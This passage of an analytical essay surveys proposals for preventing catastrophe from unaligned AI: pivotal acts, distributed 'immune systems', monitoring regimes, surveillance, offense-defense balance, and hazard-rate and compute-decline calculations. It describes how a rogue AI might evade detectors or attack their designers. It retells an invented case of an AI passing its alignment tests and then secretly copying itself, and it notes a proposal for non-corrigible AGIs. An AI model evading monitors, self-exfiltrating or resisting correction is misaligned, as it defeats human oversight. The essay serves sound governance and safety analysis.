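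He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example when an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is developing one unsafely. But he objects to AGI developers planning to build these weapons themselves.

Several readers found this too hopeful. Their best argument concerned gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. One commenter pointed out that the world hadn't banned it, despite plenty of ideas for regulation and frightening demonstrations. He added that AI is the harder case because people already know what a plague looks like and there is no giant economic incentive to make pathogens worse. Yudkowsky called Critch's plan for emergency powers "obviously impossible in real life" and told him to get gain-of-function research banned first, as that should be vastly simpler. Critch answered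 that if he were betting from outside the universe, he might take Yudkowsky's side, but that it wasn't productive to give up on mainstream institutions.

About a year later, the first commenter reviewed his forecast and thought he should lose some credit for it. There was still no ban on AI capabilities research, and he didn't expect one, but governments had moved marginally closer to stopping such work. That is weak evidence for Critch, though it counts against the view that demonstrations never change anything.

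The same commenter complained more generally that Critch lists the problems with acting alone but never compares them with the problems of acting together. He thought a company aiming to act alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to carry out its pivotal act, even after counting the hostility it would provoke. He gave no calculation, and another commenter's argument made the claim look doubtful. After a company melts the world's GPUs, every government will regard it as an enemy. Unless it can defend itself, they will destroy it and rebuild the chip factories. So it needs an AI that can defeat every army, and afterwards it probably has to govern, or at least persuade the existing governments to go along. An AI that could do all of this safely doesn't seem much easier to build than a fully aligned one.

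Another reader doubted that intentions affect the race much, because companies already have more than enough reasons to race. This seems a fair objection to Critch's point about rivals, but it doesn't address his points about the company's own staff.

### An immune system built in pieces

In his second essay, Critch distinguishes a pivotal outcome, a large change that puts humanity on a safer path, from the ways of reaching it. He calls it a pivotal act when one institution imposes the change, and a pivotal process when many institutions each bring about part of it.

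Critch's "AI immune system", a secure internet with devices that shut down equipment running rogue AI, could come about through a single act or through a process shared by many groups. In the process version, one group of companies might design the electromagnetic pulse emitters, several states might install them in their own territories, and others might secure the satellites and household devices. Critch thinks this would be safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once. He also thinks it would be easier, since nobody would alarm others by planning to change the world alone, and no company would have to staff itself with people who think like villains.

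Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that a weak pivotal act doesn't exist. He thinks people shouldn't try to get the whole result from one source because doing so is dangerous. But he asks readers to assume that the immune system would be enough to protect the world, and he doesn't claim that humanity will manage to build it. The essay therefore compares two approaches without showing that either would succeed.

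Yudkowsky addresses that gap in his comment. He asks who would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refuse. He calls the operator of the emitters a "world global dictatorship" and asks whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, who would control the drones, and whether the dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens. He also asks what "way more secure" means, and whether superhuman AGIs would have to rewrite the world's software so that nobody could hack it. If so, the immune system would need strong AI before it could protect anyone.

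A commenter who builds hardware and software systems for a living disputed the last point. He wrote that people can already make computers that are effectively impossible to hack remotely, if each one does a single job, never runs outside code and accepts very few kinds of message. Another commenter replied that a machine that looks for rogue AI can't be that simple, because it has to read whatever passes through the network, including what the rogue AI sends.

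The engineer proposed a group of machines to read the traffic. An attacker might take over any of them, so they could send only short alerts in a fixed format to a central supervisor, and people would review each alert before anyone acted on it. An attacker who took over a machine could cause a false alarm or suppress a true one, but could not easily take over the supervisor. The engineer also pointed out that the system could fail to detect a rogue AI even if nobody hacked it. He wasn't convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any definite behavior.

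The other commenter saw four possibilities, all of them unattractive:

- The detector is imprecise and acts quickly, so it shuts down nearly everything.
- It is imprecise and acts reluctantly, so a rogue AI can probably go unnoticed.
- It is precise and nobody ever updates it, so its designers must have solved a very hard problem once and for all.
- It is precise because its designers keep updating it, so a rogue AI can attack the designers and their updates.

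If a detector checks a billion computers every day, wrongly flags one in a million, and automatically destroys those it flags, it will destroy 1,000 harmless computers a day. A modest office could review that many false alarms before anything was destroyed. This is a strong reason not to let the detector destroy computers without human review.

### Copied minds that keep watch

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, also commented under Critch's second essay, proposing a pivotal act that he liked better than melting GPUs. He links to the comment as his own in the discussion of *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022). He suggests using AGI to build whole-brain emulations (detailed computer copies of human minds) and running thousands of very fast copies of the best thinkers. Unlike Arbital's fifty copied researchers, who were supposed to solve alignment, these copies would "keep tabs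 on the world's AGI progress" and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened, without mass destruction of property.

This proposal, from a defender of pivotal acts, amounts to monitoring and enforcement. Its appeal is that the watchers would be people, whose values others roughly understand, rather than an alien mind, though somebody would still have to trust the AGI that builds the copies. Readers of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* had already discussed a similar idea, and one of them noted that an AI good enough at neuroscience to copy a brain would have to be quite general. Under the post about safe AGI, the commenter aogara added that early advanced AI would probably lack the necessary experiments on human brains, so more dangerous kinds of AI might well arrive first.

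Bensinger welcomes pivotal processes as one more option but does not want people to rule out pivotal acts. A plan with many steps and participants has more places to fail, and it may obscure which step saves the world, making that step's flaws hard to see. He also points out that "safer" can mean causing less harm directly or reducing harm overall. When the FDA barred COVID tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the chance that a bad test would hurt someone, but the lack of tests harmed far more people. A careful coalition might likewise cause no accident itself but act too slowly to prevent someone else's. This is a good argument against delay for its own sake, but it doesn't show that a company acting alone would do better, since the company might cause the disaster it fears.

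In the replies, one of Bensinger's opponents put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2 to 5 percent. Bensinger gave the same range for pivotal processes, assuming that something saves the future. Neither man derived his figure from anything, so the estimates are mainly evidence of how little the arguments had changed their views.

### How much warning there will be

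Kosoy traces much of the disagreement to the speed of AI progress. If progress is fast enough, one actor will have a transformative AI while nobody else is close, and whatever that AI does will determine the future, which makes it a pivotal act almost by definition. If progress is slow, many actors will have AI of similar strength for years, and they can react to each other and to their mistakes, as Christiano expects.

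She also gives a model in which slow progress becomes fast with little warning. Christiano had earlier described AI progress as a hyperbola. AI helps to improve AI, so capability x grows in proportion to its own square:

dx/dt = x²/c, which gives x = c/(T − t)

The constant c sets how fast the curve grows, and the curve climbs smoothly until it becomes infinite at time T. Kosoy suggests taking the higher of two such curves, one for AI that helps researchers in mundane ways and one for AI designed to improve itself, which starts out worse.

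For example, the mundane curve might be 20/(20 − t) and the self-improvement curve 2/(12 − t), with t in years. At the start, the mundane AI is six times as capable. The curves cross shortly after year 11, when both equal 2.25, and progress becomes ten times as fast. An observer in year 11 who extends the mundane curve would expect the explosion in nine years, but it is only one year away. The numbers are invented, but they show that smooth progress so far doesn't guarantee that governments will have time to assemble an immune system in pieces. Kosoy finds fairly fast progress plausible, though she expects transformative AI to arrive later than either Christiano or Yudkowsky does.

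She shares some of Christiano's dislike of the term "pivotal act", which she thinks assumes too much and leads to unproductive political arguments. She prefers "AI defense system", meaning a defense against unaligned AI. Her term leaves open whether the system is a fleet of machines, a treaty organization or something else. She still accepts one of Yudkowsky's requirements, that alignment research has to deliver an aligned AI capable enough to be useful in such a system.

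### Is monitoring that works a pivotal act?

Whether monitoring could replace a pivotal act depends partly on what the term means. "Pivotal act" combines an effect, the end of the danger, with a form, a single large action. If only the effect matters, a treaty with inspectors that holds until people have solved alignment is a pivotal act, even if thousands of officials in dozens of countries carry it out over decades. On this reading, successful monitoring can't replace a pivotal act because it already counts as one.

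If a pivotal act must also be a single action by one actor, the treaty doesn't qualify, and whether the world needs a pivotal act is an open question. But Yudkowsky's argument against weak acts is about their effect. To show that one actor has to end the danger in a single action, he would also need to claim that many actors can't cooperate well or quickly enough. The possibility of very fast progress and his doubts about politics both support that claim, but neither follows from the definition of a pivotal act.

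The two sides disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Bensinger says a pivotal act fails if it only delays disaster. He thinks it must be a fast, discrete action that starts an ongoing process to keep AGI from spreading. Aogara, who prefers many layers of safety to a single act, calls both Bensinger's emulations and Critch's emitters "AI-assisted monitoring". The two sides still disagree about how powerful the AI has to be and who should control the means of stopping others.

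| Proposal | How strong must the AI be? | Who can stop other projects? |
|---|---|---|
| One company burns all GPUs | Able to hold off every government | The company |
| Bensinger's emulations | Able to work out how to copy a brain | Whoever runs the copies |
| Critch's immune system | Able to recognize rogue AI, and perhaps to secure the internet | States and companies, each for its own part |
| Christiano's many contributions | Roughly a match for a rogue AI | Governments, through ordinary policy |
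| Kosoy's defense system | Capable enough for the defense, whatever form it takes | Left open |

Dividing control among many states answers much of Critch's worry about fear and racing, because no single company can turn the system on its rivals. But if each state controls the emitters on its own soil, the network can stop a company or a criminal there, though not the state itself. If that state defects, others have to act across its border to stop it, and that takes the same force whether one government supplies it or thirty do. Against a hostile great power, Critch's process therefore has to rely on the agreement that Christiano says is so hard to reach.

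The power required may also grow with time. Bensinger asked aogara what would happen once anyone could train a world-destroying AGI on an ordinary personal computer. Aogara expected governments and large companies to keep a sizable lead over individuals. He thought they wouldn't have to prevent every home-built AGI, because their stronger AI could expose such a system's plans and deny it resources. He cited nuclear non-proliferation and American export controls on advanced chips as evidence that governments can be competent. His answer works only if the defenders' AI is aligned as well as stronger, and if a weaker AI can't do irreparable damage before they contain it.

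## Scenarios in which aligned AI keeps watch over other developers

Aogara's answer to Bensinger depended on defenders who have stronger AI than the people they watch, and who can trust it. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described how the world might get such defenders and what they would do. His method, which he calls a nearcast, is to assume that powerful AI arrives in a world much like today's and ask how people should handle it.

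In Karnofsky's scenario, a leading AI company called Magma has good reason to think that within a year it can build transformative AI, such as a system that could automate nearly all scientific research. Magma has six months to two years before there is much chance that someone else deploys a comparable system. The scenario also includes an International AI Agency (IAIA), which might be a private nonprofit that companies let in voluntarily or an agency backed by a treaty. Its staff track AI projects and try to get the dangerous ones changed or shut down. Their main asset is that governments respect their advice, and some governments may have already passed laws that let them act on it quickly.

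Karnofsky assumes Magma and IAIA both act for the good of humanity and trust each other. He admits this assumption is rosy and says he chose it to bring out as many useful strategies as possible. The scenario is therefore a plan for careful people, and it gives no reason to expect that such people will be in charge.

### Before and after the first safe system

Magma may cause a catastrophe if it deploys a powerful system that turns out to be misaligned, but if it holds back, someone less careful may cause one instead. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield in which one mine is big enough to endanger all the racers.

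He divides the story into three phases. In the first, nobody has a system that is both very powerful and reliably aligned. Magma works on alignment, guards its model weights against thieves, and looks for deals with competitors, perhaps mergers, so that no company feels it has to hurry. It publishes evidence about the danger and about which safety methods work, but withholds whatever would mainly help others build AI faster. IAIA finds out how close each company is to dangerous AI. It can criticize a careless company in public or endorse its careful competitors, and cloud providers might then prefer to rent chips to the companies it endorses.

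The second phase begins when Magma has good reason to believe that one of its powerful systems is safe. Other developers can still build dangerous systems, so Magma and IAIA use the safe one to guard against them. By the third phase, the risk from misaligned AI is low everywhere, and the main worry is how people will use AI that obeys them, including in attempts to seize power.

Karnofsky thinks that when the second phase begins, Magma will have made only a particular system safe enough for particular uses, and will have to do so again for each stronger system. Two forecasters later estimated the chance that Magma, a careful company in the lead, would avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI. One put it at 25 percent, with a range from 10 to 50, and the other at 56 percent, with a range from 42 to 78.

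### What Magma's AI does, and what governments do if it fails

Several of the jobs Karnofsky gives safe AI involve monitoring. Two companies might agree to let each other's AI check their projects for signs of danger, with the AI designed to pass on only what matters for safety. Governments could use AI to search the world for dangerous projects. Magma could search public data and data from its own products for traces of rogue AI. If IAIA has enough authority, it might also require companies to accept "monitor AIs" that can obstruct a misaligned system as well as report it.

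Magma's AI also repairs security holes and does paid work before a rogue AI can profit from either, which uses up what Christiano calls free energy. Magma might sell these services only in states that let IAIA inspect their AI projects. To stay ahead, Magma also uses each safe system to help align the next.

Governments could still resort to force. Karnofsky points out that the United States already looks for secret nuclear weapons programs abroad without permission, and that it might try to stop them with anything from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare or military attack. He thinks it could treat an AI project the same way if the project uses huge amounts of compute and its owners have said nothing about their safety practices. If milder measures can't prevent a dangerous deployment, IAIA may recommend that governments suppress AI development by any means necessary. Powerful AI could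 help governments do this through better surveillance, weapons or persuasion.

As a last resort, Karnofsky would consider deploying a system that has a real chance of being catastrophically misaligned, if others were about to deploy something worse. He wants a high bar for this, because people are naturally biased toward thinking the world is better off if they act first. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes a similar hypothetical choice during the Second World War, in which physicists have calculated a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and need ten more years to settle the question. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have wanted to wait, but might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first. A monitoring agency that could tell them how far the German project had got would have removed much of that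 pressure.

### Containment at every moment

Karnofsky hopes that, at any given time, careful actors together can contain careless ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned AI or by preventing it from causing a catastrophe after its release. He expects that if careful actors gave up AI development altogether, careless ones would end up with the more powerful systems.

A simple model shows how the two kinds of containment are related. Let s be the share of the world's AI resources in careless hands, and suppose the defenders need k times the resources of an attacker to prevent a catastrophe. They can contain the careless if

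(1 − s)/s ≥ k, or equivalently s ≤ 1/(1 + k)

Suppose safe AI needs k times the resources of dangerous AI to prevent a disaster. If k is 5, careless developers can hold up to about 17 percent of the resources without disaster. If k is 20, they can hold less than 5 percent, and if k is 1,000, about 0.1 percent. When k is small, safe AI can deal with the results if a few projects escape the inspectors, but when k is very large, the inspectors have to find almost every project before its owners release anything. Nobody knows what k is, and it probably differs between threats such as computer attacks and engineered diseases. Karnofsky worries that it may be large enough for dangerous AI to do catastrophic damage even when safe AI has several times the resources. In that case careful actors would have to stop practically all dangerous deployments, so he turns to the drastic measures.

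Magma, a hypothetical AI developer, also has to stay ahead of its rivals. If it has a one-year lead but needs eighteen extra months to make its next system safe, rivals who skip the safety work will finish six months before it does. Karnofsky finds the situation nerve-wracking even if safety adds only 10 percent to the effort, because so many developers could decide to skip it. Monitoring could help Magma keep its lead by stopping them. Karnofsky thinks reliable worldwide monitoring could remove most of the threat and partial monitoring could provide more time, but he doesn't estimate how much.

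### Watching everyone

IAIA watches AI projects, but Bostrom had earlier asked what it would take to watch everybody. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. "By default" here means in a world where states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives.

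In one of Bostrom's examples, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries. These materials are too common to control, and harsh penalties wouldn't deter people who don't mind being caught. If one person in a million would use such a bomb and a million people can make one, the chance that somebody does is about 63 percent. If ten million people can make one, it is more than 99.99 percent. Bostrom concludes that the police would have to catch people while they were still preparing.

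Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to the cloud. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer" for review. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Bostrom calculates that if the cost falls to about $140 per person a year, continuous surveillance of the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP.

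The AI in this system only assists human analysts, who would have to check its alarms. If it raised one false alarm per person per year among 7.7 billion people, and each took five minutes to review, the offices would need about 220,000 officers working eight hours every day. Bostrom thinks that states could already handle a considerable part of the danger from individuals and small groups if they made full use of existing technology.

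The danger comes from whoever controls the system. Bostrom includes safeguards such as automatic blurring of intimate body parts and close supervision of the officers by both AI and people, but a ruler could use the same cameras to find every member of the opposition. Bostrom says almost nothing about such downsides because he thinks they are already familiar, and he warns readers not to infer that the objections are weak. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and only identifies what a general protection against black balls would require. Readers of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of the proposal, debated this point, and its author agreed that Bostrom gives a reason for surveillance rather than an overall verdict.

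How much surveillance AI calls for depends on what a dangerous project requires. As long as it requires tens of thousands of specialized chips, inspectors can watch chip factories and data centers and leave everyone else alone. If a home computer becomes enough, AI will resemble the bomb made from glass and batteries, and only something like the freedom tag could catch every attempt. So the threat to liberty grows as algorithms improve, even if the monitoring AI never becomes dangerous.

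Surveillance of citizens also leaves out the most powerful defectors, which are states. Bostrom observes that a state's perfect control within its borders doesn't help when the state itself has a strong incentive to do something destructive. He says the world would need effective global governance to prevent that. Critch's network of emitters also lacked this kind of agreement between great powers.

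### Why attack may be easier than defense

Steven Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that even if careful developers get powerful, aligned AI first, in many scenarios it would fail to protect the world from AGIs that nobody controls. He reasons that attack may be easier than defense, the defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust good AGIs enough to let them do what defense requires. He adds that defense may require preventing uncontrolled AGIs from ever existing. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

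Nuclear weapons show how lopsided the contest could be. A rogue AI would only have to trick or provoke one nuclear state into firing at another, for instance with a convincing false warning of an attack. The defenders would have to block every way this could happen, and an AI that repairs software can't remove the warheads unless the governments that own them agree.

Trust is a separate difficulty. A good AGI might report a rogue system spreading through a foreign power grid and recommend shutting the grid down within ten minutes. If its operators insist on checking the report, they may act too late. If they let it act on its own, they depend entirely on its alignment, and a mistake could start a war. One of the three extreme measures that Byrnes thinks might work is to build friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning that people can't correct them or switch them off. This avoids the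 delay because the AGIs can act without human approval. The other two are to prevent by force the creation of any AGI, and to build a massive defense against all AGIs after one has caused a catastrophe. He thinks all three are unlikely, partly because responsible people will be reluctant to use AGI aggressively.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) examines another handicap, which is that an aligned AI's owners have to obey the law. A security company's AI could protect its customers' computers but couldn't break into a stranger's. A police AI could act only after a rogue system had broken a law, and only inside its own country. An army's AI could cross borders, but the other country might treat that as an act of war. Meanwhile, a rogue AI can steal money, copy itself onto hacked servers and pay people to do tasks for it. The defenders have some advantages too, including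 legal access to money and staff, and the cooperation of the authorities.

This handicap matters less before anyone has released a dangerous system. According to the essay, a government with enough political support can already stop an AI project fairly easily without using any AI. Without that support, it can't do so legally, even if it owns an aligned superhuman AI. That favors monitoring over later defense, because once an inspector finds a project during training, a court order can stop it. In most countries, then, public support limits what can be done more than technology does.

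The essay recommends many layers of defense, so that one layer can catch what another misses. If three independent layers each miss one attack in ten, all three together miss one in a thousand. But the layers have to protect against the same attack. Secure computers won't stop a rogue AI that can win with an engineered disease alone. The essay therefore holds that the whole defense fails if attack beats defense in any single field that is enough for a takeover.

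It also includes an invented story in which a logistics AI passes every alignment test and then secretly copies itself into other systems. Separate monitors detect its unusual network traffic and heavy use of computing power, and people disconnect it in time. The story illustrates why monitoring should continue after a system passes its tests, but it isn't evidence that monitoring would work, since a cleverer AI might leave no unusual traffic. The essay concludes that the balance between attack and defense is uncertain.

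### Rivals with obedient AI

Byrnes and Karnofsky are mainly concerned with AI that escapes its makers' control, while *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Seth Herd, 2024) is about the dangers of AI that obeys its makers. Herd expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders, because people who run AGI projects like power and because obedience seems easier to produce than good values. He also expects fairly slow progress, so the first AGI couldn't send out tiny robots to melt GPUs. Its owners would have to sabotage rival projects by breaking into their software, then set up elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones. This pivotal act would consist mostly of monitoring, and Herd thinks it could fail or lead to nuclear war.

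If nobody attempts it, more and more people will own AGIs that can improve themselves. Any owner could order an AGI to hide, build robot factories underground or in space, make itself more intelligent and then attack. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma that the owners play only once. Each gains by attacking first, whatever the others do, though they would all be better off if nobody attacked. He fears that the worst owner will strike first, because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction.

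The risk of an attack grows with the number of owners. If each has a 1 percent chance of giving the order and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is about 5 percent with five owners and 63 percent with a hundred. The owners wouldn't really be independent, since one who expects an attack has more reason to launch one. Still, this suggests that monitoring would help a lot just by keeping the number small. Herd thinks people could survive for a while if a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligences, but not indefinitely, unless the AIs find ways to cooperate that no human has thought of. He compares this to nuclear deterrence, which has held so far with nine participants.

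One commenter saw a contradiction in this. The commenter argued that if the first attack wins, the same abilities should make a pivotal act feasible, and that if a pivotal act is too hard, the first attacker can't stop others from building new AI and displacing him. Herd agreed that the abilities are the same, but replied that decent owners may put off using them until the harm is much greater or somebody worse has used them. After the discussion, he concluded that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread, even at some risk.

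He hopes for a milder outcome. The first owners would declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits of their AGI to win over other governments, and use the AGI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. They would then use it to work out how to give an AI good values. Another commenter suggested dividing the new wealth widely enough that nobody would want to strike first. Herd thought this might keep a small group of owners stable, and they could then jointly prevent anyone else from joining them. He also mentions universal surveillance by a loose coalition of AGIs. Encryption might protect people's privacy in such a system, but he doesn't know whether that is possible.

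A third commenter thought governments could pause AI for decades by monitoring only the most advanced chip manufacturing, provided that new chips needed regular authorization codes to keep working. Herd doubted that such a lock could withstand a state that possessed the chips. He also thought existing chips are probably enough for AGI once algorithms improve a little.

### Could the defenders simply be richer?

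In *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, Otto Barten (2023) describes three ways to keep anyone from ever building an unaligned superintelligence. An aligned AI could perform a pivotal act, governments could limit access to advanced AI for as long as necessary, or aligned superintelligences could keep defeating unaligned ones. Barten expects attack to beat defense, so he favors regulation. He notes that the options overlap, since a state that used aligned AI to enforce its rules would be doing something close to a pivotal act, though probably a legal one.

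A commenter disputed his view of defense, arguing that an AI aligned well enough to do research and run industry and security forces could advance to the limits of technology and build an enormous industrial base in space. Any later AI would be hopelessly behind in resources, even if it caught up in technology. The defenders could block engineered diseases with physical barriers, detectors and sterilization. They could find any software flaw that a poorer attacker could find, and they could send millions of interceptors against each nuclear missile. If some weapon could still destroy everything, the richer civilization would discover it first and could ban it. On this view, the world needs a lasting ban on new AI only if people fail to align the AI they already have.

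This is the best case for letting safe AI do the defending, but in the resource model above, its strength depends on the defenders' head start. If their resources double every year, they will have 1,024 times the resources of someone who begins ten years later from the same starting point. That is enough even if defense needs a thousand times the resources of attack. But they will have only twice the resources of someone who begins one year later. The argument is therefore strongest in the distant future and weakest just after the first AGI, when the defenders' resources haven't had time to grow.

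In a related objection, Barten said AI may become able to take over the world before it can build much industry in space. He also expects most people to find an alien industrial power terrifying, whatever its makers say about its values, and thinks an AI aligned with people would have to respect their wish to restrain it. The commenter answered that growth this fast could soon let one power disarm its rivals safely. Each side would then have to choose between racing to expand and making a deal it could verify or trust. So even on the hopeful view, the rivals need a way to check on each other during the first few years.

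Another reader of Barten thought the choice between regulation and a pivotal act was false. Like Christiano, this reader expected many smaller contributions to add up, with regulation allowing time for new technologies that would in turn strengthen regulation.

Someone else asked what sort of government could guarantee for centuries that nobody builds AGI. Democracies divide power because they can't count on officials to be good, and an agency that could suppress every secret project could probably suppress a rebellion too. Barten replied that people would keep their democracies and freedoms, and only some companies and researchers would have to give up work they wanted to do. His answer is reasonable as long as regulators need to watch only large data centers, but it doesn't cover a world where anyone can train a dangerous system at home.

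### When the AI becomes dangerous

The jobs in these scenarios require AI of very different strength, and some could begin long before Magma has a safe powerful system.

| Job | AI it requires | Could it begin before anyone has safe powerful AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching records and pictures for hidden projects | An analyst's tool | Yes |
| Screening video of suspicious behavior | A classifier, with people checking its alarms | Yes |
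| Inspecting a rival's project by agreement | About as good as a human expert | Probably |
| Repairing software before a rogue AI attacks it | About as good as the attacker at finding flaws | Only against weak attackers |
| Competing with rogue AI for money and influence | Comparable to the rogue AI in general ability | No |
| Disabling a hidden project that a state protects | Strong enough to be dangerous | No, though governments could use ordinary force |

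In Karnofsky's scenario, Magma's AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe when Magma builds its first transformative system, before Magma has used that system to stop anybody. Karnofsky therefore relies on aligned AI rather than weak AI, as Christiano does, and he says the situation looks much better if Magma's systems pass the key safety tests on the first try.

A commenter on Barten's essay feared that AI might spend a long time, possibly forever, "smart enough to kill us, not smart enough to save us". He thought that defending reliably takes more intelligence than destroying. If he is right, the second phase might never begin, because each system would be too dangerous for careless people to own but too weak to protect anyone else from those people. Human inspectors with weak tools would have to prevent a catastrophe for that whole time.

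It may be possible to stop just short of this. A reader of *Planning for extreme AI risks*, another plan for a company called Magma, discussed a pause at around the time AI overtakes the best human experts. He would prefer to pause shortly before that, once AI has made alignment research more than three times as fast. Magma could then use weaker AI to prepare for overwhelming AI. But this only works if its competitors pause too, or if somebody makes them.

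Barten also concludes from this that if governments can keep everyone except a few trusted companies from building dangerous AI, they can use nearly the same rules to stop those companies too. In Karnofsky's terms, monitoring good enough to protect Magma's lead for ten years would also let Magma wait ten years before taking its own risk. Karnofsky would still go ahead because he thinks monitoring will probably miss some dangerous AI, and Magma will need strong AI to deal with it. The choice between waiting and going ahead depends on how quickly an enforcement system without strong AI would begin to miss dangerous AI.

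## How long enforcement could hold: calculations

Inspectors have to succeed every year, but a defector has to succeed only once. The hazard rate h_t is the chance that a defector succeeds in year t if none has before. If it is 1 percent, the world has a 99 percent chance of getting through that year. To get through T years it has to get through each of them in turn, so the chance is a product:

S(T) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

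At a constant hazard rate of 1 percent a year, the world has about a 37 percent chance of getting through a century (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 500 years. Any constant rate above zero eventually brings that chance arbitrarily close to zero, which is the arithmetic behind Yudkowsky's claim that restraint only delays the disaster.

If the rate starts at 2 percent, twice as high, but falls by a tenth of its value each year, the yearly rates add up to 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 over all time. The chance that no defector ever succeeds is then about 82 percent. In general, this chance is above zero if the yearly rates have a finite sum and each is below 100 percent.

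The annual risk of failure can keep falling and still fall too slowly for enforcement to last. If the risk is 1/50 in the first year, 1/51 in the second, 1/52 in the third and so on, the chance of surviving T years is 49/(49 + T). That is one half after 49 years, about a third after a century and 5 percent after a thousand years. So anyone who says that monitoring could work indefinitely has to explain why the risk would fall quickly.

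It could easily rise instead. If defectors make n attempts a year and each has a chance q of getting past both the inspectors and the enforcers, then

h = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With ten attempts a year, the authorities have to stop 99.9 percent of them to keep the yearly chance that one succeeds near 1 percent. Better inspection lowers q, the chance that any given attempt succeeds, but cheaper training lets more people try. Suppose the yearly chance starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every year. Enforcement then has a 97 percent chance of holding for five years and a 28 percent chance of holding for ten. Success over the first five years would therefore be weak evidence that enforcement will hold for the next five.

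Most people who favor monitoring don't need it to last forever, because they hope researchers will solve alignment in the meantime. If researchers have a chance a of doing so in each year that the world survives, and if that ends the danger, they finish before a defector succeeds with probability

a(1 − h) / (h + a(1 − h))

If a is 4 percent and h is 1 percent, this is about 80 percent. If h is 5 percent instead, it is 43 percent. An imperfect enforcement regime can therefore be well worth having if alignment research is making progress, but it only delays the disaster if nobody is working on alignment or nobody can solve it.

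### The shrinking training run

The number of possible defectors depends largely on how much compute a dangerous AI requires. If algorithmic progress divides that amount by a factor g every year, a fall by a factor F takes

t = ln F / ln g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. In the earlier example, a coalition closes every unauthorized project with more than 1,000 chips and a dangerous AI at first takes 100,000, so the limit is safe until the requirement has fallen a hundredfold.

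| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 1,000 chips are enough | Years until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| 20× | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 2.8 |

Chips also get cheaper, so more people can afford them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which is a factor of only 1.4 a year. If the compute needed also falls threefold a year, the cost falls a hundredfold in 3.2 years, instead of the 4.2 it would take without cheaper chips. The paper illustrates the combined effect with a program that classifies pictures with 93 percent accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

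The last column of the table shouldn't be taken as a forecast. After ten years of decline at 6× a year, a single chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could do the equivalent of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about seventy minutes. The compute needed presumably stops falling at some point, and how long enforcement can last depends heavily on where. If a dangerous run still takes a building full of chips at that point, inspectors could in principle watch such buildings indefinitely. If the decline continues until a home computer is enough, as Yudkowsky expects it eventually will, no limit on large projects can last.

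### Two estimates of the speed

The two most relevant estimates of g both date from December 2025, and one is up to ten times the other.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, start by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. Three of the five authors work at Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, and two at Google DeepMind. They assume that among models built with the same methods and data, capability C rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

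C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with exp(Δb/k) times less compute. The paper's estimates of 0.168 for k and 0.297 for Δb give exp(1.77), or about 6 times less compute each year.

The weak part of the calculation is k, which, for lack of data, the authors could estimate from only three families of four models each, all versions of Meta's Llama. Two families imply yearly gains of 4× and 5×, and the third implies 20×. The authors are suspicious of the third but found no strong reason to leave it out. Their overall range is 1× to 50×. At 1× the coalition's limit never expires, and at 50× it expires in fourteen months. When they look at the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rises to 9×, with a range of 3×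 to 40×.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, uses a more direct method. For each level of capability, the author tracks the least compute any model has used to reach it and fits a line to the decline over time. For models released from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell by a median of 16× a year across levels, and by a weighted average of about 60×. At those rates, it would halve every two to three months. For the following year, the author more cautiously expects 20×, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 200×.

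The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The MIRI estimate measures catch-up, or how soon someone can cheaply repeat what a leader has already done. A follower has shortcuts the leader lacked. He knows the result is possible, he may have heard how the leader achieved it, and he can train a small model on a large one's answers, which is called distillation. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models from their main analysis to isolate what a model gains from its own final training run. The MIRI estimate includes them because a real follower would use any available help.

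Another reason is that a single outlier can distort a trend line in MIRI's direct method, even though the method uses more models than the twelve behind k. The estimated yearly gain is 2× at one level of capability and about 30,000× at another. Ho and colleagues tried nearly the same method in an appendix, got estimates from 2× to 400× with a median around 10×, and judged it unreliable.

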